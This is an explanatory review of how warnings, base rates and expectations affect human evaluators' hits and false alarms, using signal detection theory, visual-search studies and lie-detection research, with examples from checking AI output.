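# How Instructions and Expectations Shape the Errors Human Evaluators Catch

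## What evaluators are told and how their error detection is measured

Human evaluators judge whether a statement, text, piece of code, image or AI output is sound. They are seldom neutral, because someone has described the job to them and they have their own expectations about how likely errors are, what kind they will be, and who will make them. Researchers have studied how expectations affect error detection in lie detection, visual search, radiology, proofreading, code review and, more recently, the checking of AI output. The same measurement problem arises in all of these areas, because an evaluator who expects errors may catch more of them simply by objecting more often, to sound work as well as flawed work.

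In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave AI models acting as reviewers an example in which a user asks an AI assistant for the best French restaurant in Nashville with suitable prices, food and service. The assistant recommends Chateau West. The example also includes the price tiers of the four candidate restaurants and seven excerpts from customer reviews. Chateau West is in price tier 3 of 4, while the other three are in tier 2, and one customer complains of an "$80 substandard meal for two". The recommendation therefore fails on budget, and another restaurant on the list, Le Sel, meets all the conditions.

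Suppose instead that two people check the answer. One is asked to rate its quality from 1 to 5, and the other is told beforehand that it contains a mistake. The first might reasonably give it a 4, since it is clear, on topic and names a real restaurant. The second will probably go through the conditions until one of them fails. If only the second person notices the price, the warning may have produced a better checker, or it may have produced someone who would also have found a mistake in the recommendation of Le Sel. Telling these apart requires showing both people some sound answers as well.

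### Four things an instruction can convey

Evaluators can be told how often errors occur, which kinds to look for, who or what produced the work, and the consequences of missing an error or flagging correct work. Most real instructions combine these kinds of information, but each probably affects evaluators differently.

A warning to evaluators can include an error rate, such as "One answer in ten is wrong." Chen and colleagues gave their AI reviewers a more general warning, that the assistant is sometimes wrong, without specifying where the errors might be or what kind. Either warning gives evaluators a reason to object more readily and might make them read more slowly, but neither contains information that would help them tell a bad recommendation from a good one.

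A targeted instruction, such as "Check the price tier against the budget," can help evaluators more because it directs their attention to the one place where the flawed and sound answers differ. But an evaluator who is focused on prices may overlook a complaint about the service.

Information about the source ("a trainee wrote this", "a language model wrote this") is less direct, because its effect depends on what the evaluator already believes about trainees or language models. The same label can therefore make one person suspicious and reassure another.

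The consequences of a wrong judgment change how much evidence a person wants before objecting, even if their beliefs about how often errors occur stay the same. For example, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that civil cases, and criminal cases with fairly lenient sentences, require less evidence for a conviction than criminal cases with severe penalties. They also cite a 1976 analysis of jury instructions in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to distinguish guilty from innocent defendants.

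This division fits reasonably well with the theoretical account in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015). In that account, a person making this kind of judgement estimates, not necessarily consciously, how similar the two categories look, how often each occurs, and what right and wrong decisions are worth. Statements about frequency and consequences bear directly on the last two estimates. Naming a kind of error can make the categories look less alike. A statement about the source matches none of the three estimates, and presumably acts by changing one of them.

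"This answer contains a mistake" is an odd instruction because it tells evaluators that there is an error but not what kind. Evaluators can't be wrong to flag the answer as a whole, so they can raise a false objection only by pointing to the wrong part. An experiment that uses this wording tests whether people can locate a flaw they know is there, which is a different skill from noticing that there is one.

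### Expectations that nobody states

The wording of a task conveys an expectation even when it contains no warning. Asking evaluators to "find the error" implies that there is one. Asking them to rate helpfulness directs their attention to other qualities, and a factual slip may have little effect on the score even if they see it.

Evaluators also form expectations from experience. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people decide whether coloured dots, shown one at a time for half a second, were blue. Half of the dots in the first 200 trials came from the blue end of a blue–purple range, but only a tenth did in the next 400, and the experimenters did not announce the change. When told after each answer whether they were right, participants became stricter and called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. Without feedback,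 the same people became more lenient and called more of them blue. Their ability to tell the two halves of the range apart hardly changed. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback notice their false positives increasing, whereas people without it notice only how often they answer "not blue" and try to correct for that. Judging dots is very different from checking an essay, but the result is a reason not to assume that a long run of sound work necessarily makes an evaluator complacent.

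A participant's beliefs about error rates can therefore differ from what the experimenter says. Lynn and colleagues point out that people tend to favour one response even in tasks where neither the frequencies nor the rewards favour it, and that they do not easily adjust when the rewards do favour one response.

Two terms for the effects of prior belief are common in this literature. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out evidence that fits what one already believes, and to give it more weight than evidence that does not. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence. Research on lying describes a related truth bias, the tendency to judge more messages honest than really are. It takes two separate measurements to tell whether an evaluator showing any of these biases failed to see a difference between flawed and sound work,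 or saw something wrong but wanted more evidence before objecting.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Researchers usually measure error detection with signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence. Psychologists developed it to study perception, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who oversee AI.

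Every judgement of "flawed" or "sound" has one of four outcomes. Flagging a flawed item is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound item is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of flawed items that the evaluator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items they flag. The base rate, which researchers on visual search call prevalence, is the share of items that are actually flawed, regardless of how many the evaluator flags.

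In this theory, each item gives the evaluator a weaker or stronger impression that something is wrong. Flawed items give stronger impressions on average, but there is overlap, so some sound items seem more wrong than some flawed ones. The evaluator flags any item whose impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the average impressions left by flawed and sound items, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between those averages. An evaluator with a positive c is reluctant to flag items, while one with a negative c flags them readily.

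Neither quantity is directly visible, but both follow from the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z gives the point on the standard normal curve with a given proportion of the area to its left, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. Both formulas can be derived by treating sound and flawed items as normal distributions with averages of 0 and d', a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold at t. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items above the threshold, so t = −z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of flawed items above it, so z(hit rate) = d' − t, and substituting for t gives the first formula. The midpoint between the two averages is d'/2, so c = t − d'/2, which simplifies to the second formula.

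### Three reviewers with the same task

A hypothetical reviewer who has received no warning flags 50 of 100 flawed answers and 10 of 100 sound ones. A warning might change these results in either of two ways.

| Reviewer | Flawed answers flagged, of 100 | Sound answers flagged, of 100 | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 50 | 10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Warned, readier to flag | 69 | 22 | 1.27 | 0.14 |
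| Warned, better at telling them apart | 69 | 10 | 1.78 | 0.39 |

The reviewer who is readier to object catches 19 more flaws than the unwarned reviewer but also wrongly flags 12 more sound answers. Their sensitivity is the same (the difference of 0.01 is rounding). Only the threshold is lower, and the unwarned reviewer could have had the same results by objecting on weaker evidence. The reviewer in the last row catches the same 19 extra flaws with no additional false alarms, which is a real gain in sensitivity.

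This sharper reviewer's c also falls, from 0.64 to 0.39, but sound answers are no more likely to be flagged than before. The unchanged false-alarm rate shows that the threshold is still at 1.28. c falls because flawed answers now make a stronger impression, which moves the midpoint up from 0.64 to 0.89, closer to the threshold.

A study that counts only errors caught would report 50% before the warning and 69% after for both warned reviewers. No analysis of those two figures can distinguish the reviewers, because they differ in how they judge sound answers, which such a study either never showed or never counted. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an extreme example in which a participant says "yes, I saw this face earlier" to all 25 faces from a list and scores 100%. The participant could have an excellent memory of the faces or no memory of them at all. Wixted notes that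 testing people on only one of the two kinds of item is still a surprisingly common mistake.

Overall accuracy is not a safe substitute, because the same warning, with the same effect on the reviewer, can raise or lower it depending on how common flaws are. When half the answers are flawed, the unwarned reviewer is right 70% of the time and the readier one 73.5%. If only 100 of 2,000 answers are flawed and both reviewers behave as before, the unwarned reviewer is right 88% of the time. The readier one is right less than 78% of the time, because it now flags 418 sound answers while catching 69 flawed ones. When flaws are rare, a stricter criterion for flagging answers generally produces fewer errors overall.

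A criterion shift can still be useful. A hospital or a bank may prefer 12 needless flags to 19 missed faults. Stanislaw and Todorov describe radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently, partly because some were more willing than others to call an image abnormal. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a lenient criterion and re-examine the positive ones with a strict one. An organisation can only plan such a procedure if it knows whether an instruction changes sensitivity or the criterion.

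Evaluators' accuracy can stay the same while the amount of evidence they require changes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. But every group that received a recommendation had a lower c than the people working alone, by 0.19 to 0.34, meaning they needed less evidence to say a theme was present. People who could use the AI to explore the evidence, but received no recommendation, did not differ significantly from those working alone. Each participant judged only ten sets in training and ten in the test, so individual values of d' and c are rough, though the group comparisons are less affected.

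In the restaurant experiment, Chen and colleagues varied how much detail the assistant gave about its own checking when it made a recommendation. Their five AI reviewers caught nearly every planted error (a known flaw put into the material so that researchers can measure detection) at every level of detail, with rates of 99.3% when the assistant gave no account and 100% when it gave the most detailed one. The most susceptible model, however, rejected 96% of correct recommendations with the most detailed account, up from 58% with none. An experiment with only flawed answers would have found almost no effect. The size of the effect in AI models isn't evidence of its size in people, but a study of human reviewers that used only flawed answers would also miss any rise in wrongful rejections.

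### What counts as a hit

The formulas require a hit rate, so researchers have to decide what counts as a hit. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people worked with a language model whose responses sometimes contained planted violations. When the model asked no clarifying questions, participants named the violation in their request on 38% of the erroneous responses and reported noticing it on 50%. Including responses on which they only suspected a problem raises the figure to 73%. Any of these figures could be reported as the share of errors "caught". Across the study, however, participants who only suspected a problem agreed with the offending paragraph 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%) and far more often than those who had noticed the specific issue (24%).

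Experts also noticed errors more often than they acted on them. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that scores teaching videos, experts rated their agreement with the system's outputs, and a rating of 2 or lower counted as a catch. By that standard, they caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of correct outputs. These rates give a d' of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, close to the values for the unwarned reviewer in the table. The experts revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and in 17% of those without. The researchers chose the cut-off of 2, which is itself a criterion, and a cut-off of 3 could only have raised both the catch rate and the false-dispute rate or left them unchanged.

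The choice of planted errors matters just as much. The same experts caught 29% of errors that put the score off by two points and 55% of those that put it off by four. If their false-alarm rate was 10% in both cases, d' would rise from about 0.73 to 1.41 even though the evaluators were the same. This makes d' hard to compare across studies with different planted errors, so a fair comparison tests two instructions on the same material. Evaluators can also miss a flaw because they stop searching before they reach it. This depends on their quitting threshold (how long or how thoroughly a person searches before deciding that nothing is there), which can't be determined from the hit and false-alarm rates alone.

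When a text makes several claims, error detection has to be scored on a unit smaller than the document. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) scores each statement separately, counting the correction of an unsupported statement as a hit and a change to a true one as a false alarm. Langer and colleagues raise a further problem for unfair outputs, which is that somebody must choose a standard of fairness before an evaluator's objection can be right or wrong.

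Sensitivity (d') is also hard to estimate from a small number of items. A person who finds all four planted errors has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of flawed items, and does the same for false alarms and sound items. Four out of four becomes 4.5/5, or 0.90, while twenty out of twenty becomes 20.5/21, or about 0.98, so a perfect score yields a higher d' on a longer test. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends estimating sensitivity across several checking tasks for this reason.

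False-alarm rates near zero, which are common in many inspection jobs, are a problem even with plenty of data. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) discusses people who watch for rare signals over long periods and detect fewer of them as time passes. This decline could come from a loss of sensitivity, which should raise false alarms, or from a stricter criterion, which should lower them. If there were almost no false alarms to begin with, they can't fall much further, and the two explanations can't be told apart.

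d' is independent of the criterion only if the impressions left by flawed and by sound items are both normally distributed with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread especially doubtful. Researchers can test it with confidence ratings, but not with simple flag-or-pass judgements, because each step on the rating scale acts as a separate threshold and supplies another pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Where a study reports only one pair, a small change in d' alongside a large change in c may be an artefact of assuming equal spread.

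## Theories of how an expectation changes search and judgement

An evaluator who has been told that errors are likely may demand less evidence before objecting, search longer, or consider for the first time that something could be wrong. They may also rely on the warning when the work contains few clues. Four theories cover these possibilities. Signal detection theory and a theory of visual search come from research on perception, and truth-default theory and the adaptive lie detector account come from research on lying. Applying any of them to someone who checks an essay or an AI's answer is an extrapolation.

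### The best threshold for flagging

Besides separating sensitivity (d') from the criterion (c), signal detection theory yields a rule for how readily an evaluator should flag an item. Suppose that a share p of the items are flawed, and that one item has left an impression of a certain strength. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often flawed items leave an impression of that strength than sound ones do. Bayes' rule combines the two:

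odds that the item is flawed = [p/(1 − p)] × likelihood ratio

A flag is a mistake only if the item is sound, and a pass is a mistake only if it is flawed. Flagging is therefore the better choice when the odds that the item is flawed exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, for instance, odds of one to four are enough. Substituting the first formula and rearranging gives β, the smallest likelihood ratio that justifies a flag:

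β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Landy, in the handbook chapter *Signal detection theory*, derives the same rule in a more general form that includes the rewards for correct decisions.

If missing a flaw and raising a needless objection are equally bad, β is 1 when half the items are flawed, so the evaluator should flag anything that looks more like a flawed item than a sound one. When 2% are flawed, β is 0.98/0.02, or 49. But if missing a flaw is 49 times as bad as a needless objection, β returns to 1. Telling evaluators how serious a miss is can therefore completely cancel the effect of telling them that flaws are rare. Landy points out that airport baggage screeners and radiologists face this conflict, because weapons and tumours are rare but missing one can be disastrous.

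Under the usual assumptions of normal distributions with equal spread, the best threshold c is the natural logarithm of β divided by d'. We can use this formula to work out what the hypothetical reviewers in the previous section would have had to believe. The unwarned reviewer, with a d' of 1.28 and a c of 0.64, behaved as if β were about 2.3. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, that is the best choice when about 31% of answers are flawed. The reviewer who became readier to flag after the warning behaved as if β were about 1.2, which fits a share of 46%. Believing that misses were nearly twice as bad as before would have had the same effect.

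Because the formula divides by d', the rarity of flaws has a much larger effect on a reviewer with weak evidence. If 2% of answers are flawed and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best policy for the reviewer with a d' of 1.28 is to flag almost nothing, which catches fewer than 1% of the flaws. A reviewer with a d' of 3 should still catch 58%. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the weaker reviewer should catch 74% of the flaws and flag 26% of the sound answers. In a batch of 10,000 answers, that reviewer would catch 148 flaws and raise about 2,560 needless objections.

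Real evaluators don't follow this rule closely. Landy notes that people seem poor at choosing a criterion when one kind of item is much more common than the other. They also act on the value of p they believe, which may differ from the true share. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment with blue and purple dots, people without feedback became more lenient as blue dots became rarer, although under the formula they should have become stricter.

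Signal detection theory predicts that expecting a higher share of flaws will raise both hits and false alarms without changing sensitivity (d'). This simple version of the theory does not predict how long evaluation takes, because it starts from an impression the evaluator has already formed.

### When to stop looking

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, propose that expectation affects two separate things, the criterion searchers apply to each object and the quitting threshold that determines how long they search before answering that nothing is there. Someone checking a ten-page document makes a similar decision about when they have read enough of it.

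The evidence came from response times as well as errors. In a simulated baggage search where 98% of bags contained a target, false alarms went up. "Present" responses did not become faster, as they should have if people were merely rushing out the usual answer, but the rare "absent" responses became much slower. In a second experiment, the share of bags with targets rose and fell gradually over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time to answer "absent" followed it up and down, while d' and the time to find a target stayed much the same.

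A longer search can help evaluators catch more flaws because they reach some they would otherwise have missed. Suppose a document contains 20 claims, at most one of which is false, and an evaluator objects to 90% of the false claims they read and 1% of the true ones.

| Claims read | Flawed documents flagged | Sound documents flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20, chosen at random | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.65 |
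| All 20 | 92% | 18% | 2.3 | −0.24 |

Any objection to a flawed document counts as a hit here, even if it targets a sound claim. The evaluator applies the same standard to every claim in both cases, but c falls sharply because reading more claims gives more opportunities to object, in sound documents as well as flawed ones. A researcher who had only the hit and false-alarm rates might conclude that the evaluator had become better at detecting errors and needed less evidence to object, when the only change was that the evaluator read the whole document.

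Raising an expectation may not produce this gain in practice. If people search more thoroughly when targets are common, their sensitivity (d') should also be higher. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons between rare and moderately common targets. They found a large shift in criterion, but sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37).

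Guessing may hide part of the gain. In *Prevalence based decisions undermine visual search* (2013), participants could report that a target was present without saying where it was. They did so more often when the search was difficult and when targets were common, and they responded similarly in an experiment with no targets. These answers add false alarms, which lower d'. An evaluator who expects a mistake in an essay but can't find one might similarly object to a sentence that is merely awkward.

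The quitting threshold also can't be the whole explanation for missed rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, cite an eye-tracking study in which people had never looked at the target in 76% of misses, which seems to support early quitting as the explanation. But when they had people monitor a continuous stream of drifting shapes, with no trial to end early, rarity reduced detection by about as much as in still displays. In another experiment, participants looked for Ts and Ls at the same time, and one letter was rarer than the other. Someone who stops early should miss both letters equally often, but people missed the rarer one more. Becker and colleagues suggest an activation threshold instead, which is roughly how strongly an object must resemble a target before the searcher examines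 it.

If that is right, making evaluators spend longer on a document may not be enough, because they could read every line and still miss a kind of error they consider unlikely.

Evaluators must also decide when to stop searching without knowing what they have missed. In many models, people learn how long to search from feedback about their misses, but such feedback is often unavailable outside the laboratory. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious, 2022) proposes that people rely on their successes instead. In its experiments, the average time it took to find a target affected when people gave up, but the variability of those times did not. By analogy, a reviewer whose first few catches were obvious typos might stop too early to find a subtle error in reasoning.

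### Believing by default

In both perceptual theories, the evaluator already knows there is something to detect. *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, deals with people who do not know this. The theory is that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that without a trigger they do not even consider the possibility of deception. Levine sees this default as useful on the whole, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time.

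Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, illustrates the default with confederates, research assistants who pretend to be ordinary participants. Real participants almost never suspect them, so the detection rate for this lie is close to zero. When participants have to rate a speaker's honesty, however, the rating scale itself is a trigger. Most experiments on lie detection therefore show how people judge messages after the default has ended. A study of AI output would have the same problem if it asked a question such as "Did you notice any errors?" after every answer, because the first such question would warn even the supposedly unwarned group.

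People often remain truth-biased even after a trigger makes them suspicious. Levine measures truth bias as the share of messages that people judge honest, and reports that this share has always been above half in his own research, even among participants he had made suspicious. Whether a trigger improves accuracy depends on what people examine next. When they judge by a speaker's general manner, they do little better than chance, because some honest people seem shifty and some liars seem sincere. Careful thought helps when they can compare the content with known facts or consider whether the speaker has a motive to lie.

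A general warning could therefore end the default without making anyone a better judge. A targeted instruction might also improve people's judgement. *ALIED* (Street, 2015) describes experiments by Blair, Levine and Shaw in which people were better at detecting lies about a crime if they knew details such as where it happened and what the thief had taken. Those details helped only when the experimenters encouraged participants to pay attention to them.

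### How the share of lies changes accuracy

Truth bias makes people more accurate on truths than on lies, so their overall score depends on the mixture of messages. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, describes a formula for this that he developed with Hee Sun Park, known as the Park–Levine model:

overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

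A trusting judge who is right about 61% of truths and 47% of lies scores 54% when half the messages are lies, which is close to the average that Levine gives for lie-detection experiments. A hypothetical suspicious judge who is right about 51% of truths and 57% of lies also scores 54%. Their scores differ at any other proportion of lies.

| Share of messages that are lies | Trusting judge | Suspicious judge |
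|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| 90% | 48.4% | 56.4% |

With lies treated as the flawed items, both judges have a d' of about 0.20. The suspicious judge has a c of −0.08, compared with 0.18 for the other judge, and so calls more messages lies but is no better at telling lies from truths. Levine similarly describes suspicion in experiments as raising accuracy for lies and lowering it for truths, with the two changes roughly cancelling out.

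In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) tested the model in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. As the model predicts, accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, with an average correlation of 0.61. This held whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched, and whether or not they knew the other person.

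Burgoon, in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*, objects that the model describes but does not explain. This seems right about the formula, which is only a weighted average and would be true of any judge. The experiments add evidence beyond the formula, because accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies could have changed with the mixture, and the straight line suggests that they did not change much. Burgoon defends interpersonal deception theory, in which people are sensitive to whether others are truthful. The reply to her, *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, attributes the result to truth bias, which on this view makes people insensitive to deception.

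Judges who adapted fully to the proportion of lies would have produced a very different graph, with accuracy high at both ends and lowest in the middle. With a d' of 0.20 and both kinds of error equally bad, the best policy is to call every message honest when 10% are lies and to call every message a lie when 90% are, which is right 90% of the time in either case. Even the trusting judge's 59.6% is far below the accuracy that calling every message honest would achieve when 10% are lies, though that policy would catch none of the lies.

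### Relying on context when the evidence is weak

Street agrees that people usually believe one another but disputes that belief is a default. In his adaptive lie detector account, people first look for information about the particular statement, such as a confession or the amount of detail. When that information is weak, they rely more on general knowledge, such as "people mostly tell the truth" or "salespeople often lie to me". On this account, truth bias is a sensible guess when most statements are true, and people should be biased towards disbelief when they expect lies.

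He also argues that truth-default theory is hard to test because its list of triggers is open-ended. A defender can count as a trigger anything that led someone to disbelieve a statement.

Street, Bischof and colleagues tested the adaptive account with 78 people in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts* (2015). They invented a trivia game whose players had all denied cheating. Participants saw one behaviour at a time, such as "higher pitched voice", and judged whether the player was lying. During 40 trials with feedback for each behaviour, participants learned how often players who showed it were honest, which ranged from 20% to 80%. The experimenters then told some participants that the game was easy, so most players had no need to cheat, and told the others that it was so hard that most must have cheated.

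This information mattered most when honest and lying players showed a behaviour equally often, which made it useless as a clue. In that case, participants who thought the game was easy judged 67% of players truthful, while those who thought it was hard judged 41% truthful. The gap shrank as the behaviours pointed more strongly to either honesty or lying.

Bayes' rule produces this pattern too. If one judge expects 70% of players to be honest and another expects 30%, a useless clue should leave their estimates unchanged, 40 percentage points apart. Seeing a behaviour that went with honesty 80% of the time in a balanced training set should move them to about 90% and 63%, only 27 points apart. The threshold formula has the same property, since rarity moves the best c further when d' is small. The adaptive account is therefore close to the claim that people roughly follow the signal detection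 rule, at least for beliefs about frequency.

The experiment gave people unusually good conditions for doing so, because they judged written descriptions of single behaviours and had just learned how much each was worth. By contrast, someone who reads a confident paragraph by a language model rarely knows how often such paragraphs are wrong.

Results with real speakers fit the adaptive account less well. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations* (2014), Street and Richardson told people that 20%, 50% or 80% of speakers would be truthful, then asked them to judge each statement throughout and at its end. The stated share influenced early judgements, but a truth bias then developed in every group. In their final judgements, people who expected mostly truths were biased towards belief, but those who expected mostly lies were not biased towards disbelief. The three preregistered studies in *Distrusting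 minds, skeptical judgments* also found that people with more trust in others were no more likely to judge statements true. This is weaker evidence against the adaptive account than the lack of a lie bias in the 20% group, because general trust is only a rough measure of how many lies someone expects in a given situation.

Street does not claim that adaptive judgements will be accurate. Relying on misleading context makes people's judgements less accurate. An evaluator who wrongly believes that most of a batch is flawed will object to sound work, most often when the work itself offers the least evidence of its quality.

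### Results that would tell the accounts apart

The theories mostly predict the same changes in hits and false alarms after a warning that errors are common, so these two rates alone can't distinguish between them.

| Account | Hits | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal detection | Rise | Rise, with d' unchanged | No prediction |
| Search termination | Rise | Rise | Longer before passing an item |
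| Truth-default | Rise, from near zero if nothing had prompted suspicion | Rise | Probably longer, since doubt takes effort |
| Adaptive lie detector | Rise, most where evidence is weak | Rise, most where evidence is weak | No increase needed, since disbelief can be as quick as belief |

Response times help identify a change in the quitting threshold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* proposes that whatever raises the quitting threshold should go with slower searches and more hits, whereas a change in criterion should go with more hits and more false alarms. This test is imperfect for long documents, because reading the whole document also creates more chances for false alarms. A stronger test would record which passages evaluators read and require them to point to the fault. If a warning still helped after everyone had read every passage, longer search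 could not explain the benefit.

Varying the strength of the evidence would test Street's adaptive account. Evaluators could check some claims against a document that shows whether they are correct, and judge others by impression alone. A stated error rate should have a much larger effect on the claims judged by impression. An equally large effect on both kinds of claim would count against Street's account, and against a signal detection model in which evaluators choose their threshold well.

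The theories disagree most sharply about the effect of warning people that errors are rare. Suppose people use an AI's answers for a practical task, and half of these people are first told that one answer in fifty is wrong. If the others vaguely assume a higher error rate, signal detection theory and the adaptive account both predict that the people told the figure will object less often. Truth-default theory predicts that they will object more often, because the figure reminds them that an answer could be wrong. The experimenter would have to count only unprompted objections, because asking either group whether the answers were correct would itself remind people that errors are possible.

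## Experiments that warn people about lies

Lie-detection experiments can test some of these predictions because the experimenters know which statements are lies. They usually include an equal number of honest statements, so they can count false accusations as well as the lies people catch.

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who judged whether statements were true or lies, without special training or equipment. On average, they were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, a difference researchers call the veracity effect.

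Bond and DePaulo also give an accuracy d of about 0.40, which is easy to mistake for sensitivity (d'). The accuracy d measures the judges' four-point advantage over guessing relative to how much judges differ from one another. The same averages give a d' of only about 0.20.

People differ much more in how readily they believe others than in how well they spot lies. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021), in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, analysed data from 50 people who each answered eight questions, lying in half of their answers, and judged everyone else's answers. The judges' accuracy averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, because each person made about 390 judgements, so the judges differed very little in skill. The share of answers they believed averaged 63%,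 with a standard deviation of 9 points. A warning is therefore probably more likely to change how readily people believe others than how well they spot lies.

Lies may be hard to detect because liars behave much like honest people, and telling someone to be more careful doesn't change that. Levine cites Hartwig and Bond's *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) for the finding that people rely more on the cues that are more informative. This suggests that the main problem is how little liars and honest people differ, rather than mistaken ideas about what liars do.

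The usual equal mix of lies and truths also makes false accusations look less serious than they would be in ordinary life. Levine (2025), in *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, reanalysed Bond and DePaulo's data with attention to this mix. Someone with average accuracy who heard 1,000 messages, 100 of them lies, would catch 47 of the lies and wrongly call 351 honest messages lies. This assumes they would judge every message as people do in the laboratory, where researchers ask them to.

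### The question is already a warning

Clare and Levine found in *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019) that people seldom assess whether a message is honest unless prompted. This finding, which truth-default theory predicts, poses a problem for almost every other experiment on lying.

According to that theory, the question "Is this person lying?" itself triggers suspicion. If Levine is right that people otherwise catch almost no lies, asking the question has a larger effect than any warning experimenters add to it. It would raise the share of lies that people catch from almost nothing to 47%, and the share of honest messages they call lies from almost nothing to 39%. The comparison is rough, partly because Levine's main example of undetected lying comes from the confederates mentioned earlier, whose lies are unlike those in a typical set of video clips.

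Experiments on suspicion therefore compare people given a strong warning with people given a milder one. A small difference between the two groups doesn't show that a warning would have little effect on someone who otherwise wouldn't have considered that a message might be a lie. Clare and Levine's study of spontaneous assessments gives a better idea of how such a person behaves than experiments that ask for a verdict on every message.

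The 54% average also comes from people who know their task is to look for lies, so it probably overstates how often people catch lies in everyday conversation and greatly overstates how often they accuse honest people.

### Opposite effects on truths and lies

The communication researcher Steve McCornack and his research assistant at the time, Levine, tested whether forewarning people about deception would counteract their truth bias. Their study of 107 unmarried couples, *When lovers become leery* (1990), found that both the suspicion the researchers aroused and a person's general tendency to be suspicious affected how accurately people detected their partner's deception. Under some conditions, aroused suspicion improved accuracy substantially. Levine later wrote that it reduced truth bias but did not eliminate it.

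McCornack and Levine proposed that people judge most accurately when they are moderately suspicious, rather than very trusting or very suspicious. Kim and Levine (2011) tested this idea against the possibility that suspicion has opposite effects on accuracy for truths and lies. They induced three levels of suspicion in 91 people, who then judged recorded interviews in which the speakers denied cheating. The results fitted the second idea better. In Levine's summary, suspicion lowers accuracy on truths and raises accuracy on lies, and the gains and losses average out.

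This is roughly what a change in the criterion would produce. It also means that a study's main result can depend on the proportion of statements that are lies, as the Park–Levine model implies. If most statements were lies, a researcher who reported only overall accuracy might conclude that suspicion improves lie detection.

Earlier findings were inconsistent. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) lists three studies in which suspicion had little or no effect on accuracy and several in which it had an effect. Stel and colleagues suggest that some studies may have found no effect because they did not analyze truths and lies separately. They conclude that suspicion "often" lowers accuracy on truths and raises it on lies, which seems about as strong a claim as these studies support, since some results don't fit that pattern. In a 1994 experiment,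 suspicion made experts less accurate but not novices, and in a 1999 experiment, accuracy on truths was highest at moderate levels of suspicion.

### Telling people how many speakers lie

An experimenter who makes people suspicious usually doesn't know how many lies they now expect. Street and Richardson avoided this problem in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations* by telling participants that 20%, 50% or 80% of speakers would be truthful. Street's doctoral thesis, *Lie Detection* (2013), gives detailed results for an experiment of this design with 83 psychology students.

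The students watched people talk about visiting a holiday destination. They knew that each speaker had recorded a true and a false account, and that students would see only one of them. While the video played, they continuously indicated whether they thought the speaker was lying. At the end they chose "lie" or "truth" and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. In every group, half of the accounts were true, so only the middle group had correct information.

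The table shows their final judgements. The last two columns follow from the group averages, with lies as the flawed items.

| Share of speakers said to be truthful | True accounts believed | False accounts believed | Correct overall | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 41% | 57% | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 67% | 42% | 62% | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 79% | 66% | 56% | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Exaggerating the number of liars barely helped students catch lies. Students who expected mostly lies caught 59% of them, compared with 58% in the group that expected an even split, but they believed 12 percentage points fewer of the true accounts. Exaggerating the number of honest speakers had a larger effect on lie detection, with students who expected mostly truths catching only 34% of lies.

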